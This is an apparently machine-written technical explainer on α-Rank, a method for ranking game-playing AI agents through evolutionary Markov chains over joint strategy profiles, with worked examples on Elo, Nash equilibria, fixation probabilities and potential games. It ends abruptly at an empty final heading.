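# α-Rank: ranking strategies in multi-agent evaluation, and its cost over joint strategy profiles

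## Why agents that play each other are hard to rank

α-Rank is a method for ranking AI agents by how they fare against one another. Researchers at DeepMind, the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Columbia University introduced it in July 2019, in *α-Rank*, by Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019). The method takes a table of results, imagines populations whose members tend to copy whichever strategy pays better, and scores each combination of agents by the share of time the populations would spend on it in the long run. Its inventors call it tractable. Critics answer that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players, and much of the later research tries to get round that growth.

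Game-playing agents that train by self-play, against copies of themselves, can become far better than humans. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that other agents are then the only real yardstick. Unlike an image classifier's score on a fixed test, such an agent's results depend on which opponents the evaluators happen to include, and those results may not fit on a single scale.

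### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a *player* is a slot in the game, such as the first or second seat at a board game, not the AI system that fills it. A *strategy* is one of the options for filling the slot, and in agent evaluation it is usually a whole trained agent. A *joint strategy profile*, or *profile*, consists of one strategy for each player. At each profile, every player receives a number called its *payoff*.

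Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, can each take either seat of a two-player game in which moving first helps a little. There are two players with three strategies each, which makes nine profiles, including three in which an agent meets its own copy. The evaluators run many games at each profile and record how often the first seat wins:

| First seat | A in second seat | B in second seat | C in second seat |
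|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If there are no draws, the second seat's payoff is one minus the entry. A *payoff table* lists every player's payoff at every profile, and the game it defines is a *meta-game* (some authors write "empirical game"). The meta-game omits the moves of the underlying game, so a player's only decision is which agent to field.

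### Where a single rating fails

The most familiar way to summarise such results is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which gives each competitor a single number. A competitor who leads by d points has a predicted win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so equal ratings mean an even game and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After every game the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was unexpected.

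If Rock, Paper and Scissors are three agents, each beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so all three get the same rating. The predicted win probability is then one half for every pairing, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, although Paper always beats Rock. The agents in the table above have a milder form of the same problem. Averaged over the two seats, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games, but all three have equal ratings.

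More data would not help Elo represent a cycle. In Elo's model, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that one agent beats another is proportional to the difference between their ratings. For any three agents, these differences sum to zero: (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that some set of ratings reproduces the win probabilities exactly if and only if the true log-odds sum to zero in the same way for every three agents. In a cycle of three, each agent is the favourite against the next, so all three log-odds are positive and cannot sum to zero.

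The condition can also fail without an obvious cycle. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds the inconsistency among three competitors who may play only Rock or Scissors. Suppose one always plays Rock, one picks evenly between the two, and one always plays Scissors, with a draw counting as half a win. The Rock specialist scores 75% against the mixed player, who scores 75% against the Scissors specialist. Multiplying the two 3-to-1 odds gives 9-to-1 odds for Rock against Scissors, but Rock always beats Scissors.

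How much this matters depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive (if one agent beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third) and lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as games with cycles in practice. Even Go has exceptions. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to seven variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, together with Zen, an older commercial program. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on a policy network, which proposes moves. With Zen they form a cycle:

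| Pairing | Measured win rate of the first-named | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. They also depend on which agents the evaluators enter, since an agent's Elo rating rises if they add many copies of an opponent that it beats.

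### Nash equilibrium and the case against it

Game theory has an older answer that does not assume a single scale of strength. A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities over a player's strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* assigns each player a mixed strategy so that no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own. The equilibrium is *pure* if every player puts all the probability on one strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though some games have only mixed ones. In the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors, each player uses each strategy a third of the time. The meta-game of A, B and C has the same equilibrium, in which the first seat wins 55% of games.

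Omidshafiei and colleagues had three complaints against ranking agents this way, and the complaints are not equally strong.

One difficulty is the time needed to compute an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. For two-player games in general, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) credits the two-player result to Chen, Deng and Teng, and reports that finding an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about exact fixed points. These results matter for meta-games with more than two players or with payoffs that are not strictly opposed. They do not apply to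 win rates in chess or Go, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

Another difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend an evening together. Going to the opera together is worth 3 to one and 2 to the other, going to the movies together is worth 2 and 3, and going separately is worth nothing to either. Both outings are equilibria. So is a mixed one in which each person picks their own favourite with probability 3/5, which earns each of them 1.2 on average, less than either outing would. A ranking based on an equilibrium could put either the opera or the movies first, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one to use. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, see no principled remedy that is also feasible to compute. For two-player zero-sum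 games, Balduzzi and colleagues have a reasonable remedy, which is to select the unique equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly.

The objection that most shaped α-Rank is that players who learn may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the two players in the example take turns switching to their best reply. They start with the first player using A and the second using C, where the first player wins only 35% of games. The first player switches to B, the second to A, the first to C, the second to B, the first to A, and the second back to C. This returns them to the starting profile, so play cycles through six of the nine profiles forever.

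Other learning rules do better in some games, but in 2019 Omidshafiei and colleagues could cite none that avoided cycling in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) then proved that for some games no rule converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the α-Rank paper, observe that the game in the proof depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and that the proof requires an especially strict kind of convergence. Without those two conditions, convergent rules do exist. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but this is useless as a model of learning because it requires computing the equilibrium first. Nobody has found a rule that takes little computation at each step and reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none exists unless every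 problem in PPAD is easy to solve.

However, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) reports that when there are enough players relative to the number of strategies each has, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Failure to converge may therefore be rare among large games with a pure equilibrium. The result does not cover games without one, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors.

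### Markov chains

If play keeps moving between strategies, one can rank them by how much time play spends on each. Omidshafiei and colleagues built a new solution concept, the Markov-Conley chain, on this idea. It uses the mathematics of Markov chains, which are processes that move at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

Take a team that fields either agent A or agent B each week. After a week with A it switches to B with probability 0.1. After a week with B it switches to A with probability 0.3. These numbers fill a *transition matrix*, C:

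| This week | A next week | B next week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the team starts with B, the probability that it fields A is 0.3 after one week, 0.48 after two and 0.588 after three, and it keeps rising towards 0.75. If the team starts with A, the probability is 0.9 after one week and 0.84 after two, and it keeps falling towards the same 0.75. The pair (0.75, 0.25) is the chain's *stationary distribution*, written π. It is the only split that another week leaves unchanged (πC = π), because the flow from A to B (0.75 × 0.1) equals the flow from B to A (0.25 × 0.3). In the long run the team fields A three weeks in four, so one could rank A above B.

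A chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution if it can get from every state to every other in one or more steps. If the team could not drop an agent after fielding it, the first week's choice would be permanent, and there would be no single π to rank the agents by.

### Evaluation before 2019

Analysts were already using imagined populations to study meta-games, but they relied mostly on pictures. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the earliest published game model estimated by simulating strategies to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Studies of auctions and Texas Hold'em poker followed, and researchers at Maastricht University brought in evolutionary game theory.

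Their standard tool was the *replicator dynamics*, which model an infinitely large population in which a share x plays a certain strategy. That share changes at the rate x(f − g), where f is the strategy's expected payoff against the current population and g is the population's average payoff. The share therefore grows when the strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. With three strategies, the shares correspond to a point in a triangle, and the analyst draws the paths the point follows. Four strategies need a pyramid, and more than four can't be drawn in a usable way.

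Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) applied this to AlphaGo in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, the year before α-Rank appeared. They drew six triangles, five of them with only AlphaGo variants. The full version of AlphaGo took over the population in every triangle that included it. In the triangle with the value-network variant, the policy-network variant and Zen, the paths circled around a mixed equilibrium, showing the cycle that the Elo ratings had missed.

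Each plot is informative but shows only three strategies. Omidshafiei and colleagues counted that covering every group of three among AlphaGo's seven variants would take 35 plots. The 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero in their own data would need 27,720. An analyst would then have to combine all the plots into one overall judgment by eye. Games in which players have different roles are awkward to plot even with three strategies, because each player needs a separate triangle and any movement in one changes the paths in the other. Tuyls and colleagues found such plots "very tedious" and analysed two simpler symmetric games instead.

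### More strategies or more players

The number of plots grows because there are more strategies. A meta-game grows much more steeply when players are added. If N players have k strategies each, there are k^N profiles (if the players have different numbers of strategies, the count is the product of those numbers). Doubling k multiplies the count by 2^N, and each additional player multiplies it by k.

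| Strategies per player | 2 players | 6 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8 | 64 | 262,144 | 68,719,476,736 |

N players with k strategies each have k^N joint profiles, so the count grows as a power of k when N is fixed and exponentially in N when k is fixed. Symmetry can reduce the count. When players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, and in an example from Tuyls and colleagues with six players and three strategies, the payoff table shrinks from 729 entries to 28. The reduction is smaller or absent in games with distinct roles, such as buyer and seller. The 56 AlphaZero agents produce 3,136 profiles in a two-player game, fewer than the 4,096 produced by twelve players who each choose between just two agents.

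## How payoffs become a transition matrix over joint profiles

α-Rank turns a payoff table into a Markov chain by way of a thought experiment. Each player has an imaginary population of m individuals, and each individual uses one of that player's strategies. From time to time an individual compares itself with another member of its population and tends to copy that member's strategy if it earns more. Very occasionally an individual *mutates*, which means that it switches to a random strategy. A game takes one individual from each population, so members of the same population never play each other.

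A formula gives every transition probability from the payoff table, the population size m and the ranking-intensity parameter α, so no simulation is needed.

### Why each population settles on one strategy

The formula depends on an argument from economics. In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) studied a single population whose members can copy only strategies already in use. Without mutation, a strategy that dies out never returns, so a population that reaches a single strategy keeps it forever, and any mixture of strategies is temporary. Biologists call a one-strategy population *monomorphic* and say that a mutant strategy *fixes* when it takes over.

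If mutations occur with a small probability ε, a monomorphic population goes a long time before a mutant appears. The mutant's strategy then either dies out or fixes, usually long before the next mutant arrives. Fudenberg and Imhof show that the population has a single strategy almost all the time, exactly two strategies for a fraction of the time of order ε, and three or more for a still smaller fraction.

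As ε shrinks to zero, one can ignore the mixtures and keep a small Markov chain with one state per strategy. The probability of moving from "everyone uses i" to "everyone uses j" is the probability that a j-mutant appears, multiplied by the probability that j then takes over the population. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that the long-run share of time the full process spends in each state converges to the stationary distribution of this small chain. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof, which covers a wider class of imitation processes.

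α-Rank needs the result for games whose players have different roles. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, supplied it by giving each role its own population. If mutations are rare enough, at most one population at a time contains a mutant, and all the others are monomorphic. Between mutations every population is monomorphic, so one can describe the whole system by naming one strategy for each player. That is a joint strategy profile, and the states of the chain are exactly the profiles.

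With two populations of 20 individuals and four strategies each, the full process has about three million states, because it records how many individuals use each strategy. Only 16 of those states are monomorphic in both populations. The number of monomorphic states doesn't depend on population size, but it grows exponentially with the number of players.

Having one population per player also simplifies the payoffs. A strategy's payoff depends only on what the *other* populations use, and they don't change until the mutant takes over or dies out. The payoff difference between the mutant and the strategy it may replace is therefore constant, and it comes directly from the payoff table. In a single population whose members play each other, a spreading mutant changes the mix of opponents that everyone meets, so its advantage can grow or vanish as it spreads.

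Veller and Hayward offer a rule of thumb for how rare mutations must be. A mutant strategy usually takes over its population or dies out within about m generations. If each individual mutates with probability μ per generation, the N populations together produce about μNm new mutants per generation, so the chance that another mutant appears before the first one's fate is settled is about μNm². To keep that chance below 5% with two populations of 50, μ must be below 1 in 100,000.

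Even this may be too lax for some games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both populations hold a mixture of heads and tails, each can keep shifting in response to the other for so long that new mutants arrive before either settles on one strategy. Veller and Hayward expect the tolerable mutation rate in such a case to shrink exponentially with population size.

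This does not affect α-Rank as a calculation, because the method takes the limit as μ goes to zero. It matters more if the chain is read as a model of real learning agents, which may all experiment at once. That interpretation is least reliable in cyclic games, which α-Rank's inventors most wanted to handle. The argument also covers only imitation, so it excludes processes such as fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the others' past behaviour and can adopt a strategy that nobody currently uses.

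### From copying to fixation

Suppose everyone in one population uses strategy σ, except a single mutant that uses τ. Let Δ be the payoff of τ minus the payoff of σ, given the strategies the other populations use. The aim is to find the *fixation probability* ρ, which is the probability that τ spreads to the whole population.

At each time step the process picks two individuals from the population at random, and the first may copy the second. Omidshafiei and colleagues use a logistic rule for this, mainly because earlier work on single populations had used it widely:

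probability of copying = 1/(1 + e^(−α × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

Elo uses the same S-shaped function to turn a rating difference into a predicted win probability. At α = 0, individuals ignore payoffs and copy half the time. At α = 0.1, an individual copies someone who earns 2 more with probability 0.55, and someone who earns 2 less with probability 0.45. At α = 1, those probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

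Next, consider a moment when j individuals use τ and the other m − j use σ. The number of mutants goes up by one if the first individual picked uses σ, the second uses τ, and the first copies the second:

P(up) = (m − j)/m × j/(m − 1) × 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ))

It goes down by one if the roles are reversed:

P(down) = j/m × (m − j)/(m − 1) × 1/(1 + e^(αΔ))

The factors for picking the pair are the same in both lines and cancel in the ratio:

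P(down)/P(up) = (1 + e^(−αΔ))/(1 + e^(αΔ)) = e^(−αΔ)

This ratio does not depend on j, so the number of mutants behaves like the number of coins held by a gambler who bets one coin at a time, always at the same odds, until they have either none or m.

Write r for e^(−αΔ), and h(j) for the probability that the mutants take over once there are j of them. Then h(0) = 0 and h(m) = 1. Since h(j) is the average of its value after the next step, the two possible changes must balance:

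P(up) × [h(j + 1) − h(j)] = P(down) × [h(j) − h(j − 1)]

Each increase in h is therefore r times the one before it. The increases are h(1), r·h(1), r²·h(1) and so on, and all m of them add up to 1. This gives h(1) = 1/(1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)). Summing the geometric series produces the fixation probability of a single mutant:

**ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ))** if Δ ≠ 0, and **ρ = 1/m** if Δ = 0.

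With equal payoffs, every one of the m individuals has the same chance of being the one whose strategy ends up everywhere, hence 1/m. For m = 50 and α = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Mutant's payoff difference Δ | Chance that the next change adds a mutant | Fixation probability ρ |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.574 | 0.259 |
| +2 | 0.550 | 0.181 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| −2 | 0.450 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
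| −3 | 0.426 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even a better strategy usually dies out, because it starts with one individual and the first change eliminates it almost half the time. If a strategy with an advantage of 2 reaches ten individuals, its chance of taking over rises to 86%. A worse strategy is more likely to lose an individual than gain one at every change. Dividing the formula for a gain by the formula for an equal loss gives ρ(Δ)/ρ(−Δ) = e^((m−1)αΔ). For Δ = 2, the bias in individual copying is only 55 to 45, but the better strategy is about 18,000 times as likely to take over as the worse one.

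The formula does not depend on the details of the copying rule. Veller and Hayward use the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each offspring replaces a random individual. If a mutant's fitness is 1 + s times that of the others, its fixation probability is (1 − 1/(1 + s))/(1 − 1/(1 + s)^m). Setting 1 + s = e^(αΔ) gives α-Rank's formula exactly.

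Payoffs affect the transition matrix only through the product αΔ. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes nothing, but multiplying them by 100 has the same effect as multiplying α by 100 for that player. Recording one player's earnings in cents and another's in dollars can therefore change the scores.

### The three cases of the transition matrix

A single mutation switches one player's strategy. A player with k strategies has k − 1 alternatives, so the number of profiles that one mutation can reach from any profile is the sum of (number of strategies − 1) over all players. α-Rank gives each of these switches the same probability, η, which is one divided by that sum. If N players have k strategies each, η = 1/(N(k − 1)).

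The entry of the transition matrix C for a move from one profile to another then falls under one of three cases:

- If exactly one player's strategy differs, the entry is ηρ, where ρ is the fixation probability for that player's change in payoff.
- If the two profiles are the same, the entry is one minus the sum of all the other entries in the row. The chain stays put when a mutant dies out.
- If two or more players' strategies differ, the entry is zero, because two populations would need mutants at the same time. The chain can still get there in several steps.

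One step of the chain thus stands for one mutation and its outcome, however many rounds of copying that takes.

The meta-game of agents A, B and C from the previous section has two players with three strategies each, so η = 1/4. Since its payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a larger α is reasonable, say α = 10 with m = 50. Take the profile (A, C), where A has the first seat and wins 35% of games. Replacing A with B would raise the first seat's payoff by 0.4, so the chain moves to (B, C) with probability 0.245. Replacing A with C would raise it by 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.216 for moving to (C, C). Both of the second seat's alternatives would lower its payoff, and the total probability of moving to either is below 10⁻⁴². The chain stays at (A, C) with probability 0.538, and it cannot reach the remaining four profiles in one step.

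When the players took turns making best replies, (A, C) always led to (B, C). From (A, C), the α-Rank chain moves to (C, C) almost as often as to (B, C), because a mutant only has to do better than the strategy it replaces and need not be the best reply.

α-Rank assumes that every mutation is equally likely, and the payoff table can't be used to check this assumption. Fudenberg and Imhof show how much such an assumption can matter in an example with one population of ten individuals and three strategies. With equal mutation rates, the long-run shares of the strategies are 0.716, 0.061 and 0.223. If users of the second strategy mutate a hundredth as often, the shares become 0.101, 0.867 and 0.032, and the second strategy moves from last place to first. In α-Rank, equal rates also mean that a player with ten strategies mutates nine times as often as a player with two.

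The size of η doesn't affect the scores, because multiplying every flow between profiles by the same number preserves the balance that defines π. η only keeps the off-diagonal entries of a row from adding up to more than one.

If the payoffs and α are finite, C has exactly one stationary distribution π. Every fixation probability is then positive, even for a strategy that does much worse. The chain can therefore get from any profile to any other in at most N steps by changing one player's strategy at a time, which makes π unique. Because the chain can also stay where it is, the probability of finding it at each profile converges to π from any starting point.

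The guarantee can fail if α is infinite, because losing mutants then never take over the population. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to avoid this: using a large but finite α, or slightly perturbing the infinite-α matrix.

### Battle of the Sexes, worked through

In Battle of the Sexes, two people choose between the opera (O) and the movies (M). The payoffs are (3, 2) at (O, O), (2, 3) at (M, M), and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Each player has one alternative strategy, so η = 1/2. Let m = 50 and α = 0.1, as in the table of fixation probabilities.

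Suppose that the chain is at (O, O). If the second player's population switches to the movies, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. The fixation probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, and half of that is 5.0 × 10⁻⁶. If the first player's population switches instead, its payoff falls from 3 to 0, and the entry is half of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. From (O, M), either player gains 2 by joining the other, so each of those moves has probability 0.181/2. From (M, O), either player gains 3, and each move has probability 0.259/2. The whole matrix is:

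| From | To (O, O) | To (O, M) | To (M, O) | To (M, M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (O, O) | 0.999995 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| (O, M) | 0.0906 | 0.8187 | 0 | 0.0906 |
| (M, O) | 0.1296 | 0 | 0.7408 | 0.1296 |
| (M, M) | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.999995 |

In this game one can find π by hand, by balancing the flow between each pair of neighbouring profiles. For (O, O) and (O, M), the balance requires

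π(O, M)/π(O, O) = ρ(−2)/ρ(+2) = e^(−49 × 0.2) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁵

The same ratio holds between (O, M) and (M, M), so (O, O) and (M, M) have equal shares. For (M, O) the ratio is e^(−49 × 0.3), or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷. Scaling the four numbers to add up to one gives:

| Profile | π |
|---|---|
| (O, O) | 0.49999 |
| (M, M) | 0.49999 |
| (O, M) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (M, O) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Pairwise balancing fails in games with cycles, where the chain keeps circulating in one direction. Finding π in these games requires solving the full system of equations πC = π.

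The equal shares of (O, O) and (M, M) in π describe a run long enough to include many switches between them. Once at (O, O), the chain stays for about 197,000 steps on average. It then spends a few steps at a mismatched profile, from which it is as likely to return to (O, O) as to go on to (M, M), so it takes about 394,000 steps on average to reach (M, M) for the first time.

The mismatch (O, M), where each person goes to their own favourite, is about 134 times as common as the other mismatch, (M, O). The chain reaches (O, M) when the person who cares less about the current outing switches away from it and loses a payoff of 2. It reaches (M, O) only when the person who cares more switches and loses 3.

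Smaller populations make mistakes more often. With α still at 0.1, the shares are:

| Population size m | (O, O) and (M, M), each | (O, M) | (M, O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.163 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.448 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.49999 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 |

Veller and Hayward solved a version of this game with payoffs of 1 and 2 and found the same pattern. The two joint outings always have equal shares, which grow with population size and selection strength. Giving the two populations different mutation rates has no effect in this game, unlike in Fudenberg and Imhof's example.

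α-Rank always returns a single π, but here that π is a tie, so the method does not choose between the two pure equilibria. It leaves out the mixed equilibrium, because no state of the chain corresponds to a mixed strategy. Veller and Hayward suggest a workaround for anyone who wants mixed strategies in such a model, which is to add a finite grid of them to the list of strategies. Each one added makes the chain larger.

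### A single population for symmetric games

A two-player game is *symmetric* if both players have the same strategies and a strategy's payoff against another does not depend on which player uses it. For such games, α-Rank has a smaller version with one population, whose members play each other. Each state is the single strategy that the whole population uses, so k strategies give k states instead of k². The 56 AlphaZero snapshots give 56 states instead of 3,136. This version also scores each agent directly, rather than scoring profiles.

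The formulas stay the same, except that η = 1/(k − 1) and Δ is defined differently. For a mutant using τ in a population that uses σ, Δ is now τ's payoff against σ minus σ's payoff against τ.

The meta-game of A, B and C is not symmetric, because moving first helps. Averaging over the two seats makes it symmetric, and A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 70% of games. Each winner's Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. C takes over a population of A's, B takes over a population of C's, and A takes over a population of B's, all with the same probability, so each agent scores 1/3. The documentation of OpenSpiel, an open-source library for research on games, shows the same result for Rock-Paper-Scissors. Its example code checks whether a game is symmetric and, if so, uses the single-population version.

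Taking Δ from the head-to-head game alone is a simplification. In Fudenberg and Imhof's example, an individual's fitness is its average payoff against everyone else in the population, including others with the same strategy. That average generally changes as the mutants spread, so the fixation probability becomes a long sum with a separate ratio for each number of mutants.

The simplification is harmless for win rates. If the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, the difference in average payoff doesn't depend on the number of mutants. It equals m/(2(m − 1)) times the head-to-head difference, or roughly half, so using averages would have the same effect as roughly halving α.

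The simplification can change the ranking in cooperative games. Suppose two copies of agent A earn 4 each when they work together, two copies of agent B earn 1 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. Head to head, A and B both get 0, so Δ = 0 and each fixes with probability 1/m. The single-population version therefore gives both agents a score of 1/2, without using the payoffs of 4 and 1. The two-population version, with m = 50 and α = 0.1, gives the profile (A, A) about 2.4 million times the share of (B, B).

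## How the stationary distribution becomes a ranking

α-Rank sorts the profiles by their shares in the stationary distribution π, largest first. These shares depend on the ranking intensity α. At α = 0, payoffs have no effect and every profile gets the same share. As α grows, populations adopt worse strategies less often. Omidshafiei and colleagues take the final ranking from values of α large enough that this almost never happens. At these values, the chain approximates the simpler Markov-Conley chain, which depends only on who gains from which switch.

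### The response graph and its sinks

The *response graph* of a game has one node for each profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if exactly one player's strategy differs and that player earns at least as much at the second profile. If that player earns the same at both, arrows run both ways.

A *sink component* is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which each profile can be reached from the others by following arrows. Every game has at least one, and play that only follows arrows eventually enters a sink component and stays there. If a sink component contains only one profile, that profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, because any player who switched would get a lower payoff.

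In Battle of the Sexes, both mismatched profiles have arrows to (O, O) and (M, M), which have no outgoing arrows, so each of those two is a sink by itself. The meta-game of agents A, B and C has a single sink that contains all nine profiles. The cycle of best replies covers six of them, and the other three, in which an agent meets its own copy, each have an arrow from the cycle and an arrow back to it.

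A *Markov-Conley chain* moves at random along the arrows inside one sink component. All switches that raise the switching player's payoff have the same probability, and all switches that leave it unchanged have a single, smaller probability. The rest of the time, the chain stays where it is.

α-Rank's own chain turns into this one as α goes to infinity. The fixation probability of a better mutant rises to 1, that of a worse mutant falls to 0, and that of an equally good one stays at 1/m. The entries of the transition matrix for single switches therefore become η, 0 and η/m. Omidshafiei and colleagues state the result as a theorem: at infinite α, their evolutionary model coincides with the Markov-Conley chains. Profiles outside the sinks end up with no share at all.

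In the meta-game of A, B and C, every profile has two improving switches leading out and two leading in, so each of the nine profiles gets a share of 1/9 in the limit.

### What Conley's theorem contributes

The response graph describes one complete switch at a time, while the replicator dynamics move continuously through populations that mix several strategies. Omidshafiei and colleagues connect the two with a 1978 theorem by Charles Conley that applies to continuous dynamics in general.

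Suppose Alice simulates the dynamics on a computer that makes a small rounding error at each step, and Bob secretly chooses the errors. A point is *chain recurrent* if Bob can always bring Alice back to it, however small his errors have to be. A *chain component* is a largest possible set of such points in which he can take her from any point to any other. Conley proved that all other points are transient, meaning that some function decreases steadily along their paths as they move towards the chain components.

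This gives every game something for its dynamics to settle into, even if they never reach an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies the replicator dynamics go round in circles, and the whole space is one chain component. In a coordination game with two strategies per player there are five, namely the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium. (The 2019 paper also credits this game with five Markov-Conley chains, but four profiles cannot form five separate sinks. There are two.)

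Arbitrarily small perturbations can push a trajectory permanently out of some chain components. A *sink* chain component is one that a trajectory cannot leave this way, and it is *asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that the replicator dynamics of any game have finitely many asymptotically stable sink chain components, and that each contains at least one Markov-Conley chain.

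The proof starts from a property of the replicator dynamics: after a change of coordinates, they preserve volume wherever all strategies are in use, like an incompressible fluid. A set that attracts everything around it would shrink that volume, so it must include points where some strategy has died out. Repeating the argument with the remaining strategies eventually leads to a pure profile. A trace of any strategy that does better, once added to this profile, grows until it takes over completely. The component must therefore contain every profile reachable from it along the arrows of the response graph, including at least one whole sink.

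The theorem shows that the sinks lie inside the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning. It doesn't show that these dynamics spend the same share of time near each profile as α-Rank's chain does. Biggar and Shames later proved, in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022), that the containment holds even without asymptotic stability.

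### Choosing between several sinks

At infinite α, the chain cannot leave a sink once it enters one. If there are several sinks, the chain's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts, and π is no longer unique. Omidshafiei and colleagues acknowledge that Markov-Conley chains therefore have a selection problem much like that of Nash equilibria.

The single-population version avoids the problem because its response graph can't have two separate sinks. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that this graph has an arrow between any two strategies, in at least one direction, so an arrow would have to leave one of the sinks.

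With several populations, α-Rank settles the choice by keeping α finite. The chain then occasionally leaves a sink, and sinks that are harder to leave get larger shares of π. Sometimes the result is a tie, as in Battle of the Sexes. *α-Rank-Collections* (Pieroth and Bichler, 2022) finds another tie in a version of Hawk-Dove, where two players contest a resource and the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the resource. The two profiles in which one player fights and the other yields each get half of π.

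Such ties can depend on the units of measurement. Multiplying the first player's payoffs in Battle of the Sexes by ten changes neither player's preferences nor the response graph. However, the smallest loss from deviating is still the second player's loss of 2 at (O, O), while at (M, M) it is now the second player's loss of 3, because the first player would lose far more than before. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the share of (M, M) rises from 0.50 to 0.99, and a larger α brings it still closer to 1.

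Omidshafiei and colleagues consider it an advantage that Markov-Conley chains do not depend on the scale of the payoffs. Rescaling the payoffs does not change the sinks or the play within them, but it can change how a finite α divides π between sinks. According to a theorem by Pieroth and Bichler, rescaling one player's payoffs should leave the limiting scores unchanged. This holds for games with one sink, but the example above contradicts it for games with several.

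### Potential games

The shares have an exact formula in *potential games*. In these games, a function Φ of the profile, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. The 2019 paper does not give the formula, but it can be derived in a few lines from the fixation probabilities.

Take two profiles s and s′ that differ in one player's strategy, and let Δ be that player's gain from moving from s to s′. As in Battle of the Sexes, the flows between them balance if

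π(s′)/π(s) = ρ(Δ)/ρ(−Δ) = e^((m−1)αΔ)

In a potential game, Δ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The ratio is then correct for every such pair at once if

**π(s) = e^((m−1)αΦ(s))/Z**

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to one. If every pair of flows balances, then πC = π, and since C has only one stationary distribution, this must be it.

The profile with the highest potential always ranks first. The order of profiles is the same for every positive α, and a larger α only widens the gaps between them. The population size m and ranking intensity α affect the distribution only through the product (m − 1)α.

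Battle of the Sexes is a potential game with its original payoffs. Its potential is 3 at (O, O) and (M, M), 1 at (O, M), and 0 at (M, O). The formula reproduces the shares in the previous section. The game with rescaled payoffs has no potential, so the formula does not apply to it.

The profile with the highest potential need not have the highest payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag. Anyone who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are pure equilibria. If (Hare, Hare) has potential 0, then (Stag, Stag) has potential −2, because a hunter who leaves (Stag, Stag) loses only 1, while one who leaves (Hare, Hare) loses 3. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the stationary probability of (Hare, Hare) is about 18,000 times that of (Stag, Stag).

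### Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors

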